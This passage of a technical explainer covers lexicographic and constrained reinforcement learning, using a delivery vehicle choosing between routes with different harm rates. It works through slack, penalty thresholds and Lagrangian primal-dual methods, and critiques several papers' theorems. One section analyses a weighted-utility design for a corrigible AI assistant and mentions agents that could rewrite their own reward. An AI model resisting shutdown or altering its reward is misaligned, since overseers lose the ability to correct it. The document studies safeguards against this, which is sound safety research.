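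On street maps of ten cities, the method took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as value iteration with fixed weights. The largest problem, New York, had 3,608 states and took about four and a half hours on a CPU and under nine minutes on a GPU.

Wray and colleagues also give an example in which no fixed weights make the lexicographic policy the only optimum. The example depends on the first reward having priority in some states and the second in others. It does not apply when the order is the same in every state, and a large enough weight can sometimes imitate such an order.

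### Why learned values almost never tie

Two actions can tie exactly on the first priority when their probabilities are known, but an agent that learns from experience has only estimates, which almost never tie. Suppose Medium and Bridge both have a true harm rate of 1%, and the vehicle has made 10,000 trips on each. The expected number of accidents is 100 on either route, but the chance that the two counts are identical is only about 3%. If the vehicle has recorded 97 accidents on Bridge and 104 on Medium, a filter without slack removes Medium, although Medium is equally safe and earns more. More trips make an exact match even less likely. The first priority therefore decides nearly every choice, often because of noise, and the second has almost no effect.

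The algorithm of Skalse and colleagues avoids this with a small tolerance τ. The agent keeps a separate table of estimated values for each reward, and each step of learning works as follows:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, the agent takes a random action in order to explore.
2. Otherwise it starts with all actions and keeps those whose estimated value on the first reward is within τ of the best. From these it keeps the ones within τ of the best on the second reward, and so on, and then picks at random from those left.
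3. It observes the new state and all the rewards, and updates every table. When it estimates the future value of a lower-priority reward, it considers only actions that pass the filter for the higher priorities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is smaller than every gap between the true values of two actions. Read literally, the second condition fails whenever two actions tie, and lower priorities matter only when actions tie. The proof works if τ only has to be smaller than every nonzero gap.

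A designer seldom knows these gaps in advance. For an arbitrary τ, Skalse and colleagues show that the loss on the first reward is at most τ / (1 − γ) in the long run. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1. They obtain a similar bound for the second reward but show that none holds for the third or any later reward without further assumptions. A tolerance that is too large can admit actions with excellent second rewards and arbitrarily bad third ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest letting τ shrink towards zero, but more slowly than the estimates converge, since otherwise the filter again separates actions that are truly tied.

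*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies lexicographic bandits, problems with one state and several options whose average rewards are unknown. Its simpler algorithm samples the options and drops any that is clearly worse than the leader on the first priority, then moves on to the second. The number of samples it needs grows with one over the square of the gap between an option and the leader, so detecting a gap a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many samples. If options tied exactly, the algorithm would sample forever, because no amount of data can confirm an exact tie. Its user must therefore tell it in advance how many options tie at each level.

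Xue and colleagues compare this requirement with the common assumption in single-objective problems that exactly one option is best. The requirement is stronger than that comparison suggests. A unique best option is typical when values are arbitrary real numbers, but exact ties are rare, and a delivery owner is unlikely to know how many of her routes have identical harm rates.

Newer bandit algorithms still filter the options in order of priority. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the total loss that get weaker with each lower priority. The bounds depend on a number w, which caps how much any option can gain on a lower priority for each unit it loses on a higher one. For the three routes, w is 3, because replacing Slow with Medium gains 3 units of reward for one point of harm. The bound for the second priority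 is therefore 1 + 3 = 4 times as large as the bound for the first. With a third priority and the same w, the third bound would be 13 times as large as the first.

### Learning priorities with gradients

Filtering requires the agent to compare its actions one by one, which is impossible when the action can be any angle of a steering wheel, for example. Policy-gradient methods avoid this comparison by describing the policy with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the expected return.

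Skalse and colleagues adapted such methods to objectives ranked by priority. Their algorithm improves the first return, then improves the second while penalizing any drop in the first beyond a small tolerance, and so on for later returns. It trains on all the returns at once but updates the policy more slowly for lower priorities.

In 2022, they compared both kinds of algorithm with three algorithms for constrained problems in three simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole without leaving a safe region, their value-based method earned the most reward of the algorithms that learned to be fairly safe. On a grid with unsafe squares, the same method was the safest but never earned any reward. The two gradient methods were about as safe there as the better of the algorithms for constrained problems, and earned more reward.

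In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acts at random, but the cars learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too difficult. This seems wrong for a safety objective, since an owner who put avoiding collisions first would presumably want a car that can't avoid them to stay parked. The algorithms also offer no protection during training, because their guarantees cover only the final policy.

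Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, enforce the priorities in each change to the policy instead. For every objective they compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. They then look for the direction d that is closest to the gradient of the lowest priority, subject to

g_i · d ≥ 0 for every higher priority i

where g_i is the gradient of objective i. The condition means that a sufficiently small step along d causes no first-order loss on any higher priority. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for speed is (−1, 1). Following the speed gradient would reduce safety. Removing the part that conflicts leaves (0, 1), which improves speed without affecting safety to first order. With more objectives, a standard iterative procedure finds d. It took about 1 millisecond with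 three objectives, against 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers, though this advantage had gone by about a hundred goals.

Under this rule alone, a higher-priority objective such as safety can stop improving, because a direction that does not harm it may not improve it either. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a priority level at random before each update and ignore all objectives below it, so some updates optimize only the top objectives.

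They trained agents to reach a goal behind an obstacle on a small map. The first priority was staying within the map, the second was avoiding the obstacle and the third was reaching the goal. The table gives average scores over ten runs of a million steps each. LPA is an earlier projection method by other researchers, and LPPO is one of the gradient methods from 2022. A perfect score is 100 on the first objective and 0 on the second.

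| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Projected gradients, no random levels | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Projected gradients, random levels | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle, and it lost much of the goal reward by doing so. In a version with two goals, the method without random levels scored 199 on the more important goal and 604 on the less important one, reversing the intended order. With random levels, it scored 587 and 459.

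A strictly lexicographic reading of the table would still rank the full method last, because its score of 98 on the first objective is below 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to leftover random exploration and count the objective as complete. This is sensible, but it means they allow slack when evaluating an algorithm that they run without any.

The same thing happened when they trained a simulated humanoid with staying upright as the first priority, moving forward as the second and saving energy as the third. Over five runs, their method scored 108 on moving forward, against 62 for a standard algorithm that adds up the three rewards with default weights, and it cut the energy penalty from 27 to 16. On staying upright, it scored 543 against 571. That difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so it may well be noise, but the experiment shows improvement only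 on the two lower priorities.

### How slack leads in a circle

Slack has two uses. It can absorb errors in the estimates, in which case the designer should reduce it as the data improve. It can also express a willingness to accept a little more harm for a large gain, in which case it stays however much data there is. In either case, it is risky to compare policies in pairs and treat close ones as tied, because policy A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C.

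Suppose the town opens a route called Quick, with a reward of 9 and 2% harm, and the owner treats routes as tied on harm if they differ by at most one percentage point.

| Comparison | Difference in harm | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and Medium | 1 point, a tie | Medium, since 7 is more than 4 |
| Medium and Quick | 1 point, a tie | Quick, since 9 is more than 7 |
| Slow and Quick | 2 points | Slow, since it is safer |

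Medium beats Slow, Quick beats Medium, and Slow beats Quick, so whichever of the three the vehicle takes, another is better. These preferences are not transitive, so neither a single score nor a lexicographic list of scores can represent them.

The algorithms avoid the circle by measuring slack from the best available option instead of between pairs. The lowest harm is Slow's 0%, so the filter keeps the routes with at most 1% harm, Slow and Medium, and the vehicle takes Medium for its higher reward. This method always gives an answer, but the answer depends on routes that the vehicle doesn't take. If Slow closes, the lowest available harm becomes 1%, so the filter keeps Medium and Quick, and the vehicle switches to Quick. The switch doubles the harm it causes, although Medium is still open and no more dangerous than before.

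Slack can also make a randomised policy optimal again. If the owner applies it to whole policies, including randomised ones, the problem becomes a constrained MDP in which she maximises reward while keeping expected harm at or below the lowest possible harm plus the slack. With the three original routes and a slack of two points, the best policy is again to take Fast a third of the time and Medium otherwise, for a reward of 8. Filtering single actions, as Wray and colleagues do, yields a deterministic policy that takes Medium and earns 7.

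The reference point also matters over time. Suppose the owner revises the vehicle's policy every year and accepts up to one more point of harm than the year before. She moves from Slow to Medium in the first year and to Quick in the second, though she would have rejected a direct move from Slow to Quick. She can stop this drift by tying the tolerance to a fixed figure, such as 1% harm. Her objective is then an ordinary limit, and if every route comes to exceed it, the objective no longer determines which one the vehicle should take.

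## When a large penalty gives the same answer

An owner who puts avoiding harm strictly first may still want to keep a single reward and subtract a very large number from it whenever something goes wrong. Designers often do this, and it sometimes produces exactly the behaviour they want, depending on what triggers the penalty. One penalty for a forbidden act can work in every environment, but the designer has to fit a penalty for causing harm to each environment. Neither kind of penalty can make an agent stop at a limit such as 2%.

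### Penalties for forbidden acts

Suppose the owner bans Fast and subtracts λ from the reward each time the vehicle takes it. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards possible on a single step, before any penalty. If the agent always has a permitted course, meaning a way to carry on without ever taking a banned action, it will obey the ban whenever

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The proof compares the best that can follow a violation with the worst that can follow obedience:

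1. An agent that takes a banned action now can at best earn r_max on this step and every later one, and it pays the penalty at least once. Its return is at most r_max / (1 − γ) − λ.
2. An agent that stays on a permitted course earns at least r_min on every step, so its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. If λ is above the bound, the second figure is higher than the first. No optimal policy therefore takes a banned action in any state it reaches.

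Optimal policies never incur the penalty, so they maximize the original reward among the permitted policies. The proof assumes nothing about the transition probabilities, so the same penalty works in every environment with those reward bounds and that discount factor.

If daily rewards lie between 4 and 10 and γ is 0.9, any penalty above 60 is enough. In the three-route town, a penalty above 3 is enough, because Fast earns only 3 more than Medium. But in another town, a single trip on Fast might open a road worth 10 a day forever, while a vehicle that refuses the trip earns 4 a day forever. There the owner needs the full 60. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 600.

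The penalty must also be large enough to make up for violations that go undetected. If inspectors notice only one banned trip in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth of the stated one, so the owner must set it ten times as high.

The guarantee fails when the agent has no permitted course of action. If every action in some state breaks a ban, the agent incurs the penalty whatever it does. An agent that foresees such a state will try to postpone the violation, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. It may also commit one violation now to avoid several later. Whether a moral ban should allow that exchange is a separate question.

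### Penalties that arrive late

A designer often knows which outcomes are unacceptable but not which actions lead to them. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for systems without randomness. In one example, a robot that rolls off a shelf is certain to break, but it breaks and receives the penalty only when it hits the floor.

A finite penalty is provably enough if there is an upper bound T on the time between the point of no return and the failure. If the penalty is above some threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. This is a sure constraint, meaning that no run may end in failure. It amounts to a ban on every action that passes a point of no return, which leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP over the states from which it can still stay safe.

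The threshold contains a factor of 1/γᵀ because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives T steps later by γᵀ. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, this factor is about 194. Delays can be arbitrarily long, so no single penalty is large enough for all environments with the same reward bounds, whereas one is enough for a forbidden act. Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer who can identify two stages of an unavoidable failure should penalize the earlier one.

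The threshold also depends on the task reward. One simulation, with γ = 0.6, involved a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite received a reward of 1 only at its equilibrium point, any positive penalty kept it safe. When it received 1 for being at roughly the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because a satellite already moving too fast to recover could still collect reward before it failed. A third reward, which subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, required a penalty of about 136, because staying in orbit could accumulate negative reward that a crash would stop.

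### Penalties for causing harm

When outcomes are random, the vehicle risks an injury on every Medium trip but incurs the penalty on only one in a hundred, so the expected penalty per trip is one hundredth of the full penalty. Still, in any one finite environment, a large enough finite penalty leads to the same choice as strict priority.

Write H(π) for the expected number of injuries under a policy π. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies that look only at the current state. Let δ be the gap between the lowest harm among them and the next lowest, and let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest expected returns. The penalty is large enough if

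λ > (J_max − J_min) / δ

A deterministic policy with more than the lowest possible harm then incurs an expected penalty at least λδ higher than that of the safest policies, which is more than it could gain in reward. Randomising doesn't help, because the reward and harm of a randomised policy are averages of those of deterministic ones. Every optimal policy therefore has the lowest possible harm and the highest reward among the policies with that harm.

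On the three routes, the returns differ by at most 6 and δ is 0.01, so the formula gives a penalty of 600. Medium earns 3 more than Slow but has 0.01 more injuries per trip, so a penalty of 300 cancels its advantage. Fast earns 6 more than Slow but has 0.04 more injuries per trip, so 150 is enough. The exact threshold is the larger of these two penalties, 300.

| Penalty per injury | Fast | Medium | Slow |
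|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 | −6 | 3 | 4 |

The vehicle takes Fast when the penalty is below 100, Medium when it is between 100 and 300, and Slow when it is above 300. Operations researchers call such figures equivalent weights. Hanif Sherali studied them in 1982 for linear programs with ranked objectives, a class that includes finite MDPs with a common discount factor.

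Now suppose the town opens a route called Bypass, with a reward of 9 and a harm rate of 0.01%. At a penalty of 400 it scores 8.96, so a vehicle that used to take Slow switches to Bypass. To keep it on Slow, the owner needs a penalty above

(9 − 4) / 0.0001 = 50,000

If Bypass were a hundred times safer still, she would need a penalty of 5 million. Since harm rates can be arbitrarily close together, no finite penalty works in every environment. The forbidden act was easier to handle because the agent either commits it or doesn't, whereas a risk can be arbitrarily small. Many owners would be happy for the vehicle to take Bypass, and the mismatch gives them reason to doubt that they wanted a strict priority.

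Even in one town, no penalty reproduces the full ranking of policies. As before, the error involves a vehicle that uses Medium for all but a tiny share of its trips and Fast for the rest. Strict priority ranks this vehicle below the mixture of one-quarter Fast and three-quarters Slow. But if it uses Fast for one trip in 2,000, it still scores about 0.75 higher than the mixture at a penalty of 50,000. A larger penalty corrects this comparison, but an even rarer use of Fast produces the same error.

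The argument also needs a finite number of actions. Suppose the vehicle can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, with a reward of 10x and a harm probability of 0.04x². Strict priority requires it to stand still. With a penalty λ above 125, its best speed is 125/λ, which shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. At low speeds, a little more speed adds far more reward than harm, and there is no smallest difference in harm that a large enough penalty could be set to outweigh. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of an agent that has to reach a target near a dangerous area. The lexicographic agent goes around the area, while the agent with a penalty cuts through part of it to shorten its path. They accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

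### Calculating the penalty

A designer who knows the environment can compute the smallest sufficient penalty without trying every policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this for agents with a moral objective and a personal one. Their approach goes back to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). In one of their examples, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which might hit someone, or carry it to a bin. The moral objective rewards using the bin and penalizes hitting people, and the designer needs the smallest weight on that objective that makes the agent behave well.

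The method first finds the policies that are optimal for at least one positive weighting. It then takes the two most ethical of these and finds the weight at which they tie. Above that weight, only the most ethical policy is optimal. For the delivery vehicle, Slow is the most ethical policy and Medium is the next, and they tie at a weight of 300.

The weight required depends on where the agent can start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to a simulated moral dilemma about a rescue. A weight of 0.53 was enough to make the agent behave ethically when every run began in the same state, but ethical behavior from every state required 3.56. A designer who tests only the usual starting point could therefore choose a weight nearly seven times too small for an agent that ends up in an unexpected state.

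Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a formula for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and the run ends if it enters an unsafe state. There is no discounting. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for entering an unsafe state to

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

or to R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max bound the rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that does end. C is the smallest difference between two policies in the chance of finishing safely, where each pair is compared in the state that separates them most. The formula resembles the earlier bound, because D times the range of rewards limits how much the returns can differ, and C corresponds to the gap δ.

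They describe this value as exact, but their theorem wrongly states that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. On the three routes, the formula gives a penalty of 600, but Slow is already the best route at about 300.

The other part, that any harsher penalty makes the optimal policy safe, needs the unstated assumption that the range of rewards includes zero. If every step has a reward of −1, the formula also sets the reward for entering lava to −1. An agent that can reach the lava in one step and the goal in ten would choose the lava, even with a slightly harsher penalty. The paper's learning algorithm avoids this mistake because it starts its estimates of both bounds at zero. It sets the penalty from the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far instead of measuring C, so accidents that lower those estimates make the penalty harsher.

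### Limits that fall between two routes

No penalty in the table gives the owner with a 2% limit her mixture of Fast and Medium. The vehicle always takes Fast when the penalty is below 100 and always takes Medium when it is just above 100. At exactly 100 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is again equally good.

Massiani and colleagues use the same kind of tie to show why their result holds only for zero risk. In their example, the best policy within the risk limit takes a risky action with probability 0.1, and the only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to follow a policy that is certain to fail.

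A different sort of penalty does work. Instead of charging for every injury, the owner can charge only for the amount by which the policy's expected harm exceeds the limit:

J(π) − κ · max(0, H(π) − 0.02)

With κ = 150, Fast scores 10 − 150 · 0.02 = 7, Medium scores 7, Slow scores 4 and the mixture scores 8. Once the vehicle has used its allowance, it can gain the most reward per extra injury by replacing Medium trips with Fast ones, which adds 100 units of reward per extra injury. If κ is above 100, the penalty for going over the limit outweighs this gain. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so the vehicle has no reason to leave any of the allowance unused. The mixture is then the only optimum. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite κ gives the constrained solution itself rather than an approximation. In general, κ has to exceed the Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty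 per unit of harm at which the agent can just meet the limit. Many algorithms adjust this multiplier during training.

This score is not the expected sum of any reward on states and actions. Fast and Medium each score 7, so an expected sum would also give their mixture 7, but the mixture scores 8.

If the limit is the lowest harm that any policy can achieve, no policy is below it, so the excess is always the policy's harm minus a constant. Penalizing the excess is therefore the same as penalizing every injury. This is why an ordinary penalty can hold an agent to zero risk, where zero is achievable, but not to 2%.

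### Infinite penalties

Every finite penalty on harm is too small for some environment, so a designer might try an infinite one. An infinite penalty gives the right answer as long as some policy carries no risk of harm. Slow scores 4, while Medium and Fast score minus infinity.

If Slow closes, the infinite penalty can no longer rank the remaining options. Multiplying infinity by 1% gives the same result as multiplying it by 4%, so Medium and Fast tie, and both tie with a route that is certain to injure someone. Almost everything a vehicle does on a public road carries some risk, so nearly all policies would tie.

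The two-part utility from Shakerinava and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps the probability of safety as a separate number, so Medium still beats Fast when Slow is closed. An infinite penalty also satisfies their Safety First axiom, but it violates independence. The owner prefers Slow to Fast, and independence requires that preference to remain if a coin toss replaces each option with a guaranteed accident half the time. With an infinite penalty, both gambles score minus infinity, so the preference disappears.

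An infinite penalty also causes a problem for a learning agent. Medium looks perfectly safe until the first accident. After that, the agent's average for the route is minus infinity, and no number of safe trips can raise it.

### Weights for several priorities

With more than two priorities, each weight has to outweigh everything below it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this construction for an AI assistant that should be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Nayebi gives it five utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing its task. He calls the combination lexicographic, but it is an ordinary weighted sum,

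α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with decreasing weights that satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅
- α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

Here B bounds the task utility, impact ranges from −1 to 0, and c_min is the smallest nonzero impact, in absolute value, that the assistant can have. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game every optimal assistant then waits, tells the truth and chooses the message with the least impact.

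The first two conditions resemble the bound for forbidden acts. The assistant either waits or doesn't, and either lies or doesn't, so a moderate weight is enough. Impact comes in degrees, and its weight depends on the smallest impact, just as the penalty on harm depended on the smallest gap. If B and α₅ are both 1 and the smallest impact is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. If the smallest impact is 0.001, α₄ must exceed 2,000.

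Nayebi also argues that no single reward satisfies the usual requirements for corrigibility across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can rewrite its own reward. His weighted sum is also a single number, but it succeeds in the one-step game because it rewards waiting directly and the game contains no action for rewriting rewards.

For tasks with several steps, Nayebi's proof requires each safety margin to exceed the most that later rewards could change, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B. Raising a weight therefore also raises the required margin. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights exist only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 at best, and recommends capping the rewards otherwise. But the proof's condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, because the margin for impact is at most α₄, while the sum of the weights is more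 than 4α₄, since the three weights above α₄ are all larger. At a γ of 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of its value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so large weights may also work for agents that plan further ahead, though this theorem doesn't prove it.

The reward formula in *EvoIdeator*, the system that proposes scientific ideas, fails to put the primary criteria first and also discourages improvement. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones gets a reward of 7. If the system revises it to meet a fourth primary criterion as well, the formula stops counting the secondary criteria and the reward drops to 4.

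The trained model nevertheless met about 3.2 of the five primary criteria on average after revising its ideas, compared with 2.7 for the model it started from. Because these averages are low, the reward for most ideas was probably just the number of the nine criteria they met, which gives no criterion priority.

### How large penalties slow learning

The guarantees behind all these thresholds apply only once an agent has found an optimal policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 on a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and a 25% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one. With small penalties, the agent learned to end its runs early by entering the lava, while with large ones it learned safe policies but took longer to settle on them. The penalty their algorithm estimated fell between these extremes.

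In the same 2023 experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and each collision ended the run. When trained with two algorithms built for constrained problems, the robot collided often, even with the cost limit set to zero. With a standard algorithm and the estimated penalty, it collided far less but also earned less reward. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which penalties also outperformed a constrained algorithm. These results concern particular algorithms, since constraining risk to zero and applying a large enough penalty give the same optimal policies whenever zero risk is achievable. They still show that a moderate penalty can be a practical choice.

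A very large penalty makes differences in reward hard to detect. Suppose Slow is closed and the vehicle has to choose between Medium, which earns 7, and Bridge, which earns 6, both with a 1% chance of harm. At a penalty of 50,000 per injury, their expected scores are −493 and −494. The score of a single trip has a standard deviation of nearly 5,000, because one trip in a hundred incurs the penalty and the rest do not. To estimate the difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, the vehicle would need about 200 million trips on each route. An agent that keeps reward and harm in separate tables can tell at once that Medium earns more, although it still needs some tolerance to treat the two harm rates as tied.

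The weights also multiply errors in learned objectives. With the example weights for Nayebi's assistant, an error of 0.06 in estimating the first utility shifts the total by about 2, which is the full range of the task utility.

A large penalty also doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet seen the harm. On Bypass, the vehicle has a 37% chance of making 10,000 trips without an accident, and until the first accident the route appears to be worth 9, whatever the penalty. Massiani and colleagues warn that oversized penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. With Bypass open, the smallest sufficient penalty is just over 50,000. The owner has to know the harm rate on Bypass to calculate it, and measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 250,000 trips.

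## Lagrange multipliers as a changing price on harm

A delivery owner with a 2% limit is unlikely to know in advance that she needs a penalty of 100 per injury. Many algorithms for constrained problems therefore start with an arbitrary value for this penalty, the Lagrange multiplier. During training, they raise it when the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and lower it when the agent is safer than the limit requires.

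### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian of a CMDP puts the limit into the objective. With H(π) as the expected number of injuries per trip and a limit of 2%, it is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (H(π) − 0.02), with λ ≥ 0

The objective L subtracts λ for each expected injury above the limit and adds λ for each one below it. A problem with several limits has one multiplier for each. If λ is fixed, the term 0.02λ is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

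The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy reaches at the price λ.

| Price per injury | Fast | Medium | Slow | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 300 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

L subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy within the limit, so that policy's L is at least its reward. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward that the limit allows, whatever the price λ. The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. Here that price is 100 and the bound is 8, which is also the reward of the best mixture of Fast and Medium.

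When the two figures agree, the duality gap is zero and strong duality holds. For finite CMDPs, strong duality follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, provided policies can be randomised. If the vehicle had to stick to one route, the table would stay the same but the best permitted reward would be Medium's 7, leaving a gap of 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for continuous states and actions as well. They assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). Slow is such a policy, since its harm is 0% and the limit is 2%.

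The proof is based on how the best reward changes with the limit on harm. For the three routes, the best reward is 4 with a limit of 0%, 7 with 1%, 8 with 2% and 10 with 4%. This curve is concave because an agent that mixes the best policies for two limits gets the average of their rewards and the average of their harms. A straight line can therefore touch the curve at 2% and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the multiplier. Around 2%, raising the limit by one percentage point raises the best reward by 1, so the multiplier is 100 per injury. At 1% the curve has a corner, and any multiplier between 100 and 300 solves the dual problem.

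Slater's condition rules out an infinitely steep line. The earlier vehicle with an adjustable speed x earns 10x and causes harm with probability 0.04x². If the limit on that probability is zero, the condition fails because no speed has a probability of harm below zero. For prices λ above 125, D(λ) equals 625/λ, which approaches the correct value of 0 as the price rises but never reaches it, so no finite price is optimal.

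Neural networks can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy. Their bound grows in proportion to the imitation error divided by 1 − γ. They concede that networks in use often output only a distribution's mean, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't choose at random between steering left and steering right around an obstacle. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with an example that the gap can also be positive when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to allow for the worst case.

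### The best price leaves the policy open

Strong duality means that, with the optimal multiplier, the unconstrained problem has the same value as the constrained one (8 in this example), but a policy that solves the first may not solve the second. At a price of 100, Fast, Medium and all their mixtures tie in the unconstrained problem, yet most of these policies either break the limit or leave part of it unused. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) states that the two problems are equivalent at the optimal multiplier, which is true of their values but not of their optimal policies.

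In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári says it is "seriously flawed" to argue that knowing the best multiplier is enough to find the best policy, and illustrates the flaw with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Alice knows that Bob chooses each option with equal probability. Every strategy then gives her expected winnings of zero, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't tell her how to play. But Bob could exploit any strategy of hers except choosing each option with equal probability. For example, if she always played rock, he could switch to paper.

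A constrained problem is a game of the same kind, between the vehicle, which wants L to be high, and someone who sets the price and wants L to be low. If f is the share of trips on Fast and the rest are on Medium, the Lagrangian is

L = 8 − 0.03 · (λ − 100) · (f − 1/3)

At λ = 100 the last factor has no effect, so L is the same whichever routes the vehicle takes. At f = 1/3 the price has no effect, so the price-setter cannot lower L. Raising the price lowers L for a vehicle that always takes Fast, and reducing the price lowers L for one that always takes Medium. Only the constrained optimum guarantees a value of 8 at every price.

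Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to treat constrained learning as training against an uncertain objective, with the agent preparing for the worst price in a set. They say that, under Slater's condition, any convex and compact set works if it contains an optimal multiplier. But the set containing only 100 meets these conditions and brings back the tie. To single out the right mixture, the set must include prices on both sides of 100.

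### Adjusting the price during training

Primal-dual algorithms play this game round by round. (The policy is the primal variable and the price is the dual one.) In the version of Paternain and colleagues, each round k has two steps:

1. Train a policy π_k, with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise L at the current price λ_k.
2. Measure the policy's harm and update the price: λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η · (H(π_k) − 0.02)).

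The step size η scales each change in the price. With η = 100, a round on Fast raises the price by 100 · 0.02 = 2, and a round on Medium lowers it by 1. Suppose the price has reached 99.5.

| Round | Price | Best route | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | Fast | +2 |
| 2 | 101.5 | Medium | −1 |
| 3 | 100.5 | Medium | −1 |
| 4 | 99.5 | Fast | +2 |

The cycle repeats forever. The vehicle chooses Fast in a third of the rounds, so on average it earns 8 and causes 2% harm. This average is the constrained optimum, although no single round achieves it.

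The average has to come out right, because the price keeps a running account of the harm. Adding up the updates over K rounds shows that

average harm − 0.02 ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (η · K)

where λ₀ is the starting price. As long as the price stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. If the price starts at 0 and never rises above 102, average harm exceeds the limit by at most about 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

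The early rounds are the most harmful because the price on harm starts at 0 and the vehicle takes Fast for 50 rounds in a row. If each round is 1,000 trips, the vehicle injures about 2,000 people before the price reaches 100, twice as many as the limit allows. In a simulator this harms nobody, but on real roads the owner would need a better starting price.

Smaller steps don't stop the cycle. With η = 10 the price stays closer to 100, but the vehicle still switches completely between Fast and Medium. Paternain and colleagues prove that their algorithm brings D(λ) close to the best constrained reward within a bounded number of rounds, and they describe this as convergence to the optimal solution. However, the theorem doesn't cover the policy. At a price of 99, D is 8.02, almost exactly the best constrained reward, but the vehicle causes 4% harm.

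The paper's experiment hardly tests this, because it permitted so little risk that a policy that never randomises was already nearly optimal. An agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap vanished with an exact solution in the first step, and shrank more slowly with a single policy update per round. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

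### A reward that changes as the agent learns

The same procedure works for much more than limits. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) covers any goal that can be written as minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure. Such goals include visiting all states as evenly as possible and imitating a human expert, where the function is the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's. A limit on average harm can be included as a convex constraint.

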